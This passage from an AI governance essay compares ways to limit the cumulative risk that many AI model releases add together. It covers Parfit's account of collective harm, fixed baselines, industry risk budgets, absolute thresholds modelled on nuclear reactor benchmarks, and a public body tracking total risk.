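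Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses harms where a single contribution makes no difference. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter left him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so neither seems to have harmed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In Mowshowitz's example, Acme and Zenith form such a group, and so do the commenter's three developers.

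But Parfit accepts marginal thinking in some cases. In another of his examples, it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but if you leave, somebody else will take your place and you could save ten other people on your own. If you credited yourself with a quarter of the 100 rescues, you would stay, because 25 is more than ten. Parfit thinks this is a mistake, because the miners will all be saved without you and the ten others won't.

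The same reasoning supports the previous section's suggestion that a company should pay for DNA screening if this would save more people than stronger safeguards on its own model. It applies when someone leaves one good project for another that does more good, but it doesn't excuse joining a group that is causing harm. A company that lowers its safeguards and keeps the money has not done anything comparable to rescuing the other ten. Equal shares may still be a fair way to divide compensation afterwards, as the court tried to do in *Barker*, even though they are a bad guide to what to do beforehand.

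### A baseline that doesn't move

Several rules could stop small increments from adding up to a large risk, but they treat harmless additions very differently. Suppose an eleventh model comes out after the ten in the table and gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Its marginal risk is zero, although it would have added 250 deaths a year if no other AI existed.

The easiest remedy for a company to adopt by itself is a baseline fixed at a past date. Splitting a release into smaller steps then achieves nothing, because the company measures each version's total increase in hazard from that baseline. If the limit is 100 additional deaths a year, the fifth release in the table fails, however small the increase from the fourth.

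Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, used a refined version of this idea. Its baseline excluded other advanced AI systems, so under the policy a catastrophic model from another company would not make one from Anthropic acceptable. But a model's risk level could fall if defenses improved or if dangerous information became more widely available through means other than advanced AI. This seems better than freezing the baseline at one date, because it accounts for improvements in safety without loosening the standard when a rival is careless.

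Under a fixed baseline, the eleventh model is as hazardous as the tenth, so its developer has to pay for full safeguards or keep the weights private, even though attackers carry on using the other ten. A fixed baseline also judges models one at a time, so it would pass any number of models that were each just below the limit, even if each one added a separate chance of a model escaping human control.

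### A cumulative budget

A budget limits the total directly. In the example, a regulator would allow AI to add 100 deaths a year, and each release would use up part of it. The first four models would exhaust the budget, and the regulator would refuse the fifth. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, notes that estimates of the severity and likelihood of harm would allow risk managers to create such budgets.

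A company could set a budget for the total hazard its own models add. This would stop it from splitting a large increase across several releases, but it wouldn't limit parallel releases by other developers. Only a body with authority over all developers could run a budget for the whole industry. That body would also need cooperation from other countries, since a developer abroad could publish a model that used up everyone else's allowance.

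This remedy is the most favorable to the eleventh model, which uses none of the budget and could be released even after the budget had run out. Its developer would have to show that it added no hazard, though, and measuring small differences takes a lot of testing. If the regulator counted any hazard the tests couldn't rule out against the budget, a harmless model with imprecise results might have to wait.

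Assigning marginal risk in order of release also favors whoever comes first. If model A came out first, its developer would answer for 200 deaths, and the developer of the equally dangerous model B would answer for 10. Companies would then have a reason to hurry their releases before the budget ran out, which a safety rule should discourage. Holding each developer responsible for 105 deaths would remove the advantage of arriving first, but B's developer would answer for much more than its release had added. A regulator could instead sell the allowances, as governments do with pollution permits, although this would favor the richest companies.

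The budget should also depend on how a developer releases its model. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can withdraw it and free up its share of the budget. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so it uses its share for as long as it remains useful to attackers.

### Absolute thresholds

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactor core damage as less than one occurrence in 10,000 reactor-years. It also argues that numbers can be useful even when experts dispute them. Critics contested the probabilities in WASH-1400, an early study of reactor accidents, but the study correctly identified seemingly minor events as a major source of risk. The accident at Three Mile Island followed that pattern four years later.

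Even with a limit on each reactor, the total risk grows with the number of reactors. If every reactor is exactly at the benchmark, a country with 100 reactors should expect core damage about once a century, and a country with 1,000 should expect it about once a decade. The benchmark keeps national risk reasonably under control because reactors are few, take years to build, and need a license. The number of AI models can grow much faster, and nobody has to license them. A threshold for AI would therefore have to apply to all models together, or become stricter as their number grew.

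At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European code of practice asks each signatory to set measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk and explain how it uses them. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of levels an important political question that governments are currently leaving to the companies. They also stress that society accepts the risk from all companies together. Nobody chose that combined level of risk, which by the earlier calculation is almost 10% if ten companies each accept a 1% chance of disaster.

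*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that governments decide how much harm is acceptable and that developers stay within that limit. It describes two ways for a developer to check, which are to compare the threshold with its best estimate of uplift or with the upper end of the uncertainty range. In the Massachusetts trial, for example, the best estimate was 1.4 and the upper end was 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the models of 2025 would pass by the best estimate and fail by the upper end. Using the upper end is more cautious, and it gives developers a reason to run larger trials.

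A threshold on the total is harsh on the eleventh model. With the industry causing 250 additional deaths a year against a limit of 100, a ban on new releases would stop the eleventh model without saving anyone. Exceeding the limit does show that something must change, but not which company should change it. Withdrawing the most dangerous closed models would help more than blocking a harmless new one.

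### A public body that watches the total

Somebody has to estimate the total before a budget or a threshold can limit it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists measuring risk so that accumulation across the industry is visible as an open problem. It names developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organizations among those who should work on it, so it is unclear who should go first. No company is well placed to make the estimate, because each sees only its own test results in full and has an interest in how the total looks.

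Government institutes are partly equipped for the task. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States already test models from competing companies, and New York's new office will receive risk summaries from several developers. Caputo and colleagues suggest that such institutes complement companies' tests of their own models with information about the wider situation, such as what malicious actors can do.

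There are also methods for estimating a total, at least for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to break attacks into steps, and connects the probabilities of those steps in one statistical model. Its baseline has no significant use of AI, so a public body could repeat the estimate every year with the latest models and see how AI's total contribution had changed. The uncertainty would be large, but a steady rise over several years would still be easy to see.

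Tracking the total would burden the developer of the eleventh model less than the other remedies. The developer would have to hand over its test results, perhaps including some it would rather keep secret, but it could release the model. However, tracking the total doesn't reduce it. A public body could decide when the total had become unacceptable, but its powers to act on that decision would have to be agreed in advance, because companies would dispute every estimate once money depended on it.

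Even with such powers, the body could not recall open-weight models. If most of the risk came from these models, it would have to rely on other defenses, such as screening DNA orders, fixing vulnerable software and preparing for outbreaks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that companies are unlikely to pay for such protection voluntarily, because everyone shares the benefits while the investor bears the costs. Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent coordination forums, modeled on those for nuclear safety and pandemics. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for the defenses themselves. The eleventh developer would then pay something even though its model had added nothing to the risk, but much less than full safeguards would cost. The money would fund protection that works whichever model an attacker chooses.
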